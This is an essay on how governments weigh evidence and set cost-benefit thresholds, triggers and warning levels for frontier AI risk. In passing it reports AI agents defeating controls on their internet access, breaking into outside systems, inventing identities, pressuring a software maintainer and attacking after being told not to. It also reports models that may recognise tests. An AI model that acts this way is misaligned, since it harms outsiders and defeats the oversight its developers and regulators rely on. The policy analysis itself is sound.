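If the risk doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the expected benefit rises from $200 million to $400 million, and the measure is still not worth its $1 billion cost. If the risk doubles from 1% to 2%, the decision doesn't change either, because the measure was already worth adopting at 1%. A doubling changes the decision only if the risk started between 0.25% and 0.5%. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) argue that American officials looked at relative risk when they should have looked at absolute risk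 in the decade after the attacks of September 2001, when the United States spent over $1 trillion more on domestic security.

Governments can also have reason to change policy when the risk stays the same. At a steady risk of 0.2%, the $1 billion measure is not worth its cost, but if new software cuts that cost to $300 million, the break-even probability falls to 0.15% and the government should adopt it. Adopting one policy can also remove the case for another. At a risk of 0.6%, the original measure is worthwhile, but not if ministers first adopt something else that halves the risk to 0.3%.

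The result depends heavily on how large a loss officials assume. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reports that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. A catastrophe that killed a million people would then be a loss of $10 trillion, and the measure would break even at 0.05%. The figures are much larger for extinction. Jones calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. In most of the scenarios Jones models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is justified, even if future generations are given no weight. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds that a society should give up a substantial share of its consumption to avoid an extinction risk that looks almost negligible.

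Some philosophers also count all the people who might live in the far future. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that this argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, so a democratic government cannot base its policy on it. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports governments spending much more on preventing catastrophes than they do now.

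When the loss is that large, almost any probability exceeds the break-even point, and the decision depends on *r*, the share of the risk that the measure removes. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, doubt that restricting AI research in democracies would lower the long-run risk, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue theirs. If a restriction raises the risk by moving the work to less careful developers, *r* is negative and no probability of catastrophe can justify the restriction. Jones's figures therefore support spending on measures that work, but do not show which measures do. Governments should put as much effort into finding out whether a measure works as into estimating the danger.

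A more basic objection is that nobody knows *p*. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) describes this as a blind spot in American regulation, where the standard methods assume that officials can estimate probabilities with reasonable confidence. The break-even rule helps a little, because officials need to know only whether the risk is above or below one figure. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's concerned and sceptical groups put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and 0.12%. Both groups should support a measure that breaks even at 0.05%, if they agree on what it costs and achieves. They would disagree about a measure that breaks even at 1%, and officials could not use the rule to work out which group is right.

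### Why cheap measures need less evidence

The break-even rule also shows how strong new evidence has to be. Suppose the official who sees a 5% chance that the risk has risen puts it at 4% if it has risen and 0.2% if it has not. The official's overall estimate is then 0.39%, below the 0.5% needed to justify the $1 billion measure. A test result with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the 5% to about 17% and the overall estimate to 0.86%. The measure is now worth adopting, although the official still thinks the risk has probably not risen.

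The table applies the same reasoning to four invented measures against a $1 trillion loss.

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Break-even probability | How sure the official must be that the risk has risen | Likelihood ratio needed, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | $10 million | 1% | 0.1% | Worthwhile even if it has not | None |
| Required safeguards | $1 billion | 20% | 0.5% | 8% | 1.6 |
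| Strict licensing | $12 billion | 40% | 3% | 74% | 53 |
| Halt to frontier training | $200 billion | 80% | 25% | Not worthwhile even if certain | No ratio is enough |

Incident reporting removes the least risk, but it costs so little that it needs no new evidence. Licensing needs far stronger evidence than any single test result discussed so far has provided. Whether a halt is justified depends on how large a loss the official assumes a catastrophe would cause. If the loss would be $10 trillion, a halt breaks even at a 2.5% risk of catastrophe, and the official would have to be about 61% sure that the risk had risen. People who disagree about a halt may therefore agree about the evidence but disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be.

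### Reversibility and the value of waiting

The rule assumes that a government must act now or never. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that governments can usually delay or start with a limited policy, and that two kinds of irreversibility then affect the decision, one favouring delay and the other early action. If a policy involves costs that nobody can recover, adopting it now gives up the chance to learn more first, so the expected harm should be well above the break-even point. If the harm is permanent, later action cannot undo what happens during the delay, so a government may be right to act even when the expected harm is below that point.

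Pindyck's simplest model quantifies the first effect. In the model, none of the policy's cost can be recovered, and the harm from each unit of pollution drifts up and down at random. The government should act only when that harm reaches *γ*/(*γ* − 1) times the ordinary break-even level, where *γ* depends on the discount rate and on the trend and volatility of the harm. With a discount rate of 4%, no trend and a volatility of 20% a year, *γ* is 2, so the harm must be twice the ordinary break-even level. Officials should not apply this multiplier to AI, because an AI catastrophe could happen all at once, whereas a government can watch the harm from pollution rise and act when it becomes too high.

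For a sudden catastrophe, the timing of the risk matters most. Suppose the $1 billion measure lasts ten years, and the ten-year risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. The average is 0.55%, so adopting the measure at once has an expected net gain of $100 million. Now suppose a one-year study would reveal which figure is right. A government that waits for the result, and adopts the measure only if the risk is 1%, loses a year of protection but avoids spending $1 billion if the risk is 0.1%. Its expected net gain is $400 million, so waiting is much better.

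That answer assumes that the money cannot be recovered and that the risk is spread evenly over the ten years. If the government could instead pay $100 million a year and stop at any time, acting at once would be slightly better than waiting, with a gain of $460 million compared with $450 million, because ministers could drop the measure after reading the study. If half of the ten-year risk fell in the first year, waiting would gain nothing even if the money could not be recovered.

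Lead time also reduces the value of waiting. If the measure takes three years to prepare and officials start only after the study, the expected gain falls to $100 million. If they prepare during the study, it is $200 million, minus the cost of preparing early. Winter and Bullock build their strategy on this point. They argue that governments need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers, so they should start now and avoid heavy regulation until the need is clear. They would have governments spend an almost unlimited amount on this, since even a 5% chance of making a difference would justify the money. That goes too far, because giving a testing body more money than it can usefully spend doesn't reduce risk any further. But their main point is sound, and it means that a government can prepare for a measure while postponing the decision to adopt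 it.

In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) uses real options theory to argue against passing AI bills early. A real option gives a company the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment, and this flexibility is worth money when the future is uncertain. Rinehart argues that regulators who hold their powers in reserve have similar flexibility, which a hasty law would use up. The argument applies only while the option remains open, and publishing a dangerous model's weights would close it.

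Waiting is also useful only if someone is learning in the meantime. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) distinguishes between learning by using a technology more widely and learning as time passes. The first may commit society irreversibly to something dangerous, while the second delays the benefits. For AI safety, what people learn depends heavily on what developers choose to study. In Gan's model, the main uncertainty is how productive safety research is, and a regulator has to write the rules before finding out. A rule strict enough to work at the lowest productivity considered costs customers 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If the regulator knew that productivity matched the model's central figure, the cheapest comparable rule would cost 4.1%. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, but they illustrate how better evidence can make protection cheaper. Gan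 also notes that a late pause cannot make up for danger people have already been exposed to.

### The debate on evidence-based AI policy

In September 2024 the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models, and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. He then asked three academic leaders for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which resulted from that request, neither supports nor opposes any particular law. It argues that evidence should include more than harms that have already happened. People can predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive damage without seeing one explode, and historical comparisons, simulations and deliberate attempts to make a system fail can all inform policy.

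Where such evidence is missing, Bommasani and colleagues want governments to generate it. They recommend that companies disclose more about their safety practices and testing, that the law protect whistleblowers and outside researchers, and that governments collect reports of harm from AI systems in use. They also want officials to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. Under the break-even rule, officials would then count only the risk that the measure could remove.

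*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that demands for evidence can be used to delay regulation. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies funded doubt about the harm they caused, then cited that doubt as a reason to wait. The paper also argues that the available evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and lawyers advise engineers not to put dangers in writing. A safe record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the 1986 disaster, but nine successes rule out only failure rates above about 28%, at 95% confidence.

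The remedy Casper and colleagues propose depends on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register a model or document its risks. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation. But they argue that it is a reason not to postpone process regulation, because the less governments know, the more they need the information it provides. They list 15 process regulation goals, including independent risk assessments and incident reporting. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine and the UK only one, the creation of an AI institute.

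The invented ten-year measure shows why such rules can be worth having even if they prevent no harm themselves. The study raised the expected gain from $100 million to $400 million, so the government should have been willing to pay up to $300 million for it. The study would have been worth nothing if ministers would have acted the same way whatever it found. Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration rule practically negligible. That is probably true of registration, but less true of an independent assessment of every frontier model. Before imposing a reporting duty, officials should be able to name a decision that the reports could change.

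The two camps hardly disagree about reporting rules. Casper and colleagues quote an article in which 17 researchers, several of whom later worked on the California report, asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy. The camps disagree mainly about expensive restrictions, and neither says how much evidence would justify them.

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to saying how strong the evidence must be. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they reject cost-benefit analysis based on subjective probabilities and ask for policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. They favour resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Many of the measures they list, such as early warning systems, better defences and protection for whistleblowers, would be useful however AI develops. They oppose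 attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI, which they call nonproliferation, because such limits are hard to enforce and make safety depend on a single barrier.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls a measure extraordinary if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. The break-even rule does not account for these features, but a decree that costs no money can still set a damaging precedent.

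The case for resilience is convincing for misuse. The NCSC thinks good security practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen, and measures such as screening DNA orders also protect against attackers who do not use AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US government has been bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. If that continues, resilience will reduce risk much less in practice than in theory. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom the follow-up responds, thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because its dangers can surprise even its developers.

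Resilience is weakest against severe loss of control, because recovery might be impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. They expect organisations to give AI systems important powers only after the systems have behaved reliably in less important roles. The incidents of summer 2026 weaken that argument, because OpenAI's agents got onto the internet by defeating the controls meant to keep them off it. But if the risk is speculative in this sense, research could resolve much of the uncertainty, so funding it now is especially valuable.

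### False alarms and missed dangers

A government can raise a false alarm, by making a costly response to a danger that isn't there, or miss a danger that is. For the required safeguards in the table, a false alarm has a net cost of $600 million, because the $1 billion spent still buys $400 million of protection against the lower risk. Missing a danger forgoes a net gain of $7 billion. That is nearly 12 times as costly, so the official needs to be only 8% sure that the danger is real.

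False alarms can do harm far beyond the money governments spend on them. Winter and Bullock describe the regulation of nuclear power as a probable example. They think regulatory barriers kept nuclear energy from competing on price, and that air pollution it could have prevented has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. The estimate depends on how much of nuclear power's high cost came from regulation, and on how many accidents the rules prevented. But restricting a technology can also kill people, so an estimate of *C* for AI should include the harm from delaying medicines and other benefits.

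When a government misses a danger, the emergency response adds to the losses from the danger itself. Jones estimates that during the COVID-19 pandemic the United States in effect spent about 4% of GDP, through lost economic activity, to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Winter and Bullock add that a government caught unprepared may regulate incompetently, harming the industry without protecting the public.

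False alarms and missed dangers also damage credibility, though this is much harder to measure. Suppose a warning would prevent $100 billion of damage if every organisation acted on it, and each false alarm makes 5% of organisations ignore later warnings. If there is a 10% chance that the next warning is about a real danger, one false alarm reduces that warning's expected benefit by $500 million. A missed danger can do similar harm, because people who were told they were safe have less reason to believe the next reassurance.

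If a government acts whenever the chance of a danger is 8%, the danger will fail to materialise more than nine times out of ten, even if every decision to act was correct. Ministers who present each precaution as a response to a proven threat will soon look foolish. They would do better to say that the danger is unlikely, explain why the precaution is still worth its cost, and publish the figures. Fear of looking weak may also lead them to do too much. Mueller and Stewart found that voters have often accepted a restrained response to terrorism, and they call avoiding overreaction "by far the most cost-effective counterterrorism measure".

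### Evidence for relaxing a policy

The break-even rule also applies to an existing measure, with *p* as the risk if the government dropped it and *C* as the cost of keeping it. Relaxing a policy can therefore be justified by evidence that the underlying risk is lower than officials thought, that the measure reduces the risk less than expected, that it costs more than expected, or that a cheaper measure would work as well. The last three can justify relaxing the policy even if the risk has not fallen.

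A measure can even deserve repeal while the risk is rising. Suppose a restriction on closed models removed 20% of the risk and broke even when the overall risk was 0.5%. Open-weight models then catch up, so the restriction removes only 2% of the risk and breaks even at 5%. If the open models have also doubled the overall risk from 1% to 2%, the country is in more danger than before, but the restriction is no longer worth its cost. The government should spend the money on something else, such as defences that work against both kinds of model.

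The United States once relaxed its controls on encryption software without any sign that the danger had gone. It had restricted exports because criminals could use the software to hide their messages, and had opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions, as Narayanan and Kapoor recount. Criminals can still use encryption, but it also became the basis of online banking and shopping, and the benefits of wide access have been very large.

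Loosening a policy often requires stronger evidence than tightening it, because part of the cost has already been spent. Suppose that $400 million of the safeguards' $1 billion cost was for setting them up. Keeping them costs only $600 million, so they are worth keeping at any risk above 0.3%, although they were worth adopting only above 0.5%. The official who was 17% sure that the risk had risen would have to become less than 3% sure before repeal made sense. That would take evidence about eight times as probable if the risk had not risen as if it had, while a ratio of 1.6 in the other direction was enough to justify adoption. Repeal also means paying the set-up cost again if the danger returns.

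Good evidence that a model is safe is harder to obtain than good evidence that it is dangerous, because failing at a dangerous task is weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability than succeeding is that it has it. A convincing case for relaxing safeguards would include tests by skilled outsiders on the strongest available model, evidence that defences would hold without the safeguards, and a statement of which future models the finding covers. Repealing a reporting rule needs particular care, because officials may then no longer receive the information they would need to recognise that it should be restored.

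In other cases the bar for loosening should be lower. If a government adopts a restriction quickly on weak evidence because the restriction is easy to reverse, equally weak evidence should be enough to drop it. Otherwise the restriction was never reversible, and officials should have demanded more evidence at the start. Winter and Bullock observe that regulations tend to last longer than people expect, so a government that relies on reversibility should write an end date into the measure and make ministers argue for its renewal. Narayanan and Kapoor's concern for liberty also supports this approach, since it leaves the burden of proof on those who want to continue a restriction.

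When a government considers relaxing a rule, how far it could undo the relaxation matters as much as how far it could undo the original rule. A developer that loosens the filters on a model it runs itself can tighten them again within days, so a limited trial can provide some of the evidence. Publishing a model's weights is permanent, so the evidence for allowing it has to cover what people could do with the model years later, with its safeguards removed and better tools available.

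## Triggers and warning levels set in advance

A trigger is an observation, named in advance, that obliges someone to review a policy or take a set action. Triggers make it harder for officials to look at the evidence first and then decide how much they need based on the answer they want. Without a trigger, ministers can find a flaw in the latest test or treat it as decisive, depending on whether they like a proposed measure.

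*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes conditions for pausing AI development that people might have set in 2020, such as AI that appears to deceive people. Models have since met those conditions or come close, and the essay concludes that companies should act as if they had promised to pause. But nobody wrote down such a promise, so the conditions may have been chosen in hindsight because models went on to meet them. People may also have learned that some of these behaviours are less dangerous than they sounded. A written trigger would not have settled the argument, but with one in place, those who wanted to continue would have had to explain what they had learned.

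Setting a trigger also saves time, because people can argue about the response before they need it. In June 2026 the US government had no settled response to models that were very good at hacking. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that Anthropic took two new models offline days after launching them, to comply with an order barring foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later the government let one of them, Mythos 5, return for a small group of users. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. An executive order that month provided for voluntary vetting of up to 30 days, but officials were still working out how it would operate. Investors and executives wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

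Triggers are also useful when danger grows slowly. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, there may never be an obvious moment to act. *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, a paper from the Singapore Conference on AI, recommends setting thresholds in advance for this reason. The thresholds it suggests range from computing power and dangerous abilities to job losses and lawsuits. It leaves open who should watch for the warning signs and who should decide whether a risk is worth taking.

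### How an if-then commitment works

The best-known triggers for AI are if-then commitments. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place or delay the model. Karnofsky (2024) explains the idea to newcomers in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. He helped develop the idea and is married to Anthropic's president, so he has an interest in how people judge companies that adopt these commitments.

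A usable commitment needs an observation, a way to measure it, an action, and someone responsible for making sure the measurement and action happen. In Karnofsky's main example, the observation is that a model can advise a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps over 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The novice has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.

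Nobody can safely measure a model's dangerous abilities directly. Researchers could instead give novices laboratory tasks that use harmless substitutes, or have a human expert play the part of the AI to find out where advice helps most. Written questions are the cheapest test, but they are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them probably lacks the dangerous ability, while passing does not show that a model has it. In biology, leading models did well on written questions in 2025 but did not significantly help novices in a laboratory trial. A commitment to add safeguards would therefore have taken effect in 2025 if it had been tied to the written questions, but not if it had been tied to the trial.

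Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that the developer acts when tests suggest the ability is near. The size of the buffer depends on the pace of progress. Suppose testers check for a hacking ability every six months and new safeguards take three months to build. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, it could grow nearly fourfold in those nine months. The developer would have to set the trigger at about 11 hours to have safeguards ready before models can manage a 40-hour attack.

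In the example, the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice, and must store the model's weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. If it cannot do both, it should not release or even keep the model. Some companies' early frameworks were vaguer. Google DeepMind's early framework defined dangerous capability levels but left the company to choose the protections case by case, so outsiders could not tell in advance what it had promised to do.

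Karnofsky is least definite about who should be responsible. Some companies involve their boards and plan outside audits, but Karnofsky does not expect voluntary promises to hold when there are large commercial opportunities, and thinks regulation will have to replace those promises. Karnofsky also accepts that early commitments may let a company stop complying if a rival that has made no such commitment is close to building a more capable model. This exception is understandable because a company that stops alone may achieve little, but it makes the commitment weakest in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

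If-then commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about the danger can agree on a trigger. Someone who thinks the ability is decades away expects the commitment to require little more than testing. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, notes that these commitments closely resemble the "blueprint" that advocates of evidence-based policy have asked for, which would match possible conditions to responses in advance. If-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, for which Karnofsky thinks it may be better to notice the trend and react.

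### Triggers in European and Californian law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations). The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act also requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. This is far quicker than passing a new law, but the Act sets no timetable for reviewing the threshold.

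A scientific panel of independent experts can send the EU AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel needs a simple majority and reason to suspect either that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can then investigate the model or place it under the stricter rules for models with systemic risk. Suspicion is a sensible standard for an alert because the investigation can supply the proof.

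Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025, during the year before its own enforcement powers began. But the Commission appointed the panel's 60 members only on 1 June 2026, so no panel existed for the first ten of those twelve months. The overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu, published five weeks later, mentions no alert. The break-ins by AI agents that companies disclosed over the following weeks would have been a natural first test of the panel's power to issue alerts. If the Commission announced each alert, with confidential details removed, developers would learn how much suspicion the panel requires before issuing one.

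California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Developers above its threshold of 10²⁶ operations must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The law recognises four kinds of incident, and three of them require harm to have occurred already. These are tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Only the fourth can include a near miss. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens during a test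 designed to provoke it.

The Hugging Face break-in killed and injured nobody, so it could fit only the fourth category. OpenAI's agents defeated the controls on their internet access during a hacking test, but a lawyer could argue that they exploited a flaw without deceiving anyone. A trigger meant to give early warning should not depend on that distinction. A simpler rule would require a report whenever a model gains access to an outside system without permission, whatever method it used.

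SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to advise the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, on whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". The Department cannot change the definitions itself, so this process is slower than the European procedure, but it has a deadline. Combining a yearly review with a regulator able to act on the result would work better than either alone.

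### Computing power as a trigger

The Department will have to consider Anthropic's statement of 4 December 2026 that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the count of operations includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks.

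Even given the statement, California's threshold may still cover some important models. In a reply to backslashN, a commenter called Vladimir_Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. But a threshold that misses most of a leading developer's models in a year, including some at the frontier, is a poor test of which models are dangerous.

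Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying only on a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs had also left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The incident involved OpenAI's models, and McCandlish said Anthropic does not know other developers' training figures, so OpenAI or the state would have to confirm his claim.

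Since June, Anthropic has urged governments to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, objects that a draft bill with that threshold would eventually cover much smaller firms (reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). Both Anthropic and Sacks can be right. If the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations this year will take about 10²⁵ in two years. The lower threshold would then be as outdated as the present one is now, and start-ups training ordinary models would have begun to cross it.

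Computing power is still the only measure that a developer can calculate before training starts and an inspector can check without judging how dangerous a model is. That makes it a good reason to test a model but a bad reason to impose expensive duties. Suppose 100 models a year cross a threshold and ten of them are dangerous. If each model gets a $1 million test and only the ten dangerous ones then need $50 million of safeguards, the total cost is $600 million. If every model above the threshold needs the safeguards, the cost is $5 billion, of which $4.5 billion is spent on models that did not need them. Sacks's objection is much weaker when crossing the threshold triggers only a test.

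OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has instead proposed that developers set limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but thinks loss alone would be a poor basis for a limit. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability, because later training had improved them. A limit on loss could therefore push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may bring its own safety risks.

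The measure can also mislead in the other direction. Radar Digital cites a METR estimate that loss at OpenAI has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, without a matching acceleration in measured ability. Anthropic would instead combine tests of the finished model with measures of its ability to escape monitoring and of how much AI contributes to building new systems. These track the danger more directly but leave more room to argue about whether a model has reached the limit. Governments could use computing power to decide which models to test, and then use these more direct measures to decide what to do next.

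### How company commitments erode

A trigger limits motivated reasoning only if people cannot quietly rewrite it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks, in which the companies say which capabilities would lead them to add safeguards or stop. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of versions. For eight of the pairs, the company had published its own account of the changes.

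Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, meaning changes to things such as a commitment's scope, threshold or consequences. For 64% of the changes, a reader of the company's account would not have learned that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction. In about half of those cases, the account mentioned the general type of commitment. The rest, which made up 30% of all the changes, were not mentioned at all.

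Some of the changes removed elements that triggers need in order to work. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI-accelerated research had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The later version refers only to "historical rates", although the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its capability levels. Without a number, almost any acceleration could count as too small. Anthropic's threshold for AI-led research still specifies a doubling, so METR had a specific figure to check. OpenAI replaced a commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access with a discretionary clause about outside testing, and did not mention this in its twelve-item list of changes.

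Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. That figure makes the frameworks look worse than they are because it leaves out 173 new commitments, which lower the share to 48% when included. A weaker commitment can also be a better one, since Karnofsky expected many early tests and safeguards to look ill-conceived within a year or two. Companies failed to identify 70% of the weakenings but only 52% of the strengthenings, which is harder to excuse.

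These percentages are approximate. AI models did much of the coding under the direction of a single author, and no other person coded the changes independently. Two other models recoded a sample and found that companies had failed to identify 52% and 55% of changes, compared with 58% under the original codes. A different coder might change the figures by several points, but probably not the conclusion that companies' accounts leave out a lot.

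The law does little to prevent this. SB 53 gives large developers 30 days to publish a materially modified framework with a justification. The EU's code of practice requires companies to log how and why the framework changed and to send each update to the AI Office within five business days. Neither rule requires companies to list every commitment they have changed, although Zhu proposes that both should. A marked-up copy showing every deletion and addition would be enough. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest.

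Governments could also restrict when a developer may weaken a trigger. If a developer weakens one while its newest model is approaching it, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer has learned that the trigger was too strict or just wants to release the model. Governments could require that weaker triggers apply only to models whose training has not yet begun. Developers could still correct their mistakes, but a last-minute change would not help them release the current model.

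### Warning levels for disease and terrorism

A warning level combines many observations into a single public judgement. Governments have used such scales for other dangers for decades, with mixed results.

Under the International Health Regulations, a government that detects a worrying outbreak answers four questions. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries? Is there a significant risk that others will restrict travel or trade? If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. Officials can answer these questions with incomplete facts, and notifying the WHO commits nobody to drastic action, so the threshold for notification can be low.

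The WHO's next, much more consequential step is the director-general's decision whether to declare an international emergency, made after hearing from a committee of outside experts. For years there was only one level, so a committee that saw a serious but uncertain danger had to choose between an emergency and nothing. The committee on COVID-19 was divided when it met in January 2020, and the declaration came a week later. Governments have since added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". The rules make the director-general alone responsible for the decision, and in 2022 he declared an emergency over mpox although the committee had not reached a consensus.

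Britain has five terrorism threat levels, each corresponding to a rough likelihood of attack. "Substantial", for example, means an attack is likely, and "severe" means one is highly likely. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, a group of analysts from several agencies, sets the level independently of ministers. Security measures at government buildings follow a separate scale, so the analysts can say that an attack has become more likely without deciding how everyone should respond. The Centre raised the level to "critical", the highest, after the Manchester Arena bombing in May 2017 and lowered it four days later.

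The United States introduced five colour-coded terrorism alert levels in 2002, running from green to red. The government didn't state what probability each colour represented, and a change in level seldom came with advice on what the public should do differently. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour, so the two lowest levels were never used nationally. People also suspected political motives. Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, later wrote that other officials had pressed for a higher level just before the 2004 election. In 2011 the government replaced the colours with alerts that describe a particular threat, recommend precautions and expire on a set date.

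The British scale is informative because outsiders know what the analysts are claiming and who is making the claim. With the American scale, they knew neither. A level that stays at yellow in safe and dangerous months alike gives people no reason to change their estimate of the danger. An expiry date helps because somebody has to find new reasons to renew the warning.

### Warning levels for loss of control

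The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale of this kind for AI, with five warning levels above normal operation. The scale is based on a method intelligence agencies use to detect threats. It tracks seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, and drifting away from intended behaviour.

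| Level | What assessors would observe |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Multiple incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
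| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrective measures failing, and harm on a large scale |

The Institute itself reported that all seven indicators had already appeared in both experiments and real use. The scale therefore started at level 2 or higher, which made its two lowest levels useless, like green and blue in the American system.

The levels also mix where an incident happened with how serious it was. In AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 invented identities, pressured a software maintainer and acted against outsiders without permission. That is arguably three indicators in one case, which points to level 4, but it happened during a test, which points to level 1. The Institute does not say whether level 4 requires all of its listed conditions or only one, so two careful assessors could place the same event three levels apart.

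Because the scale counts incidents without adjusting for how much people use AI, the level could rise even as each agent becomes safer. It also rises only after models have behaved badly. If loss of control emerges gradually, as the Institute expects, the incidents should give some warning, but a sudden failure in an unreleased model might come without any. The scale doesn't specify what action each level requires or who declares it, so a government that adopted it would still have to decide what it must do at level 3.

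A narrower trigger would avoid most of these problems. For example, a government could say that if a model attacks an outside system in more than 1% of AISI's simulated runs after a clear instruction not to, the developer must keep it off the open internet until a new version passes. GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 would probably have failed this test, since both still attacked in roughly a tenth of runs after such an instruction. AISI would need about 300 runs without an attack to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. A model that recognised the simulation could pass without being safe, so AISI would also have to report how often the model appeared to know it was being tested.

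### Who declares that a model has crossed the line

Even when a trigger is precise, someone has to announce that a model has met it. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024) suggests an agreement that would take effect when AI comes too close to loss of control, as judged by the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States, China and other countries. A reader called harfe objected that this leaves others to work out the crucial detail later. The proposal also assumes that the institutes would be free to announce an unwelcome answer.

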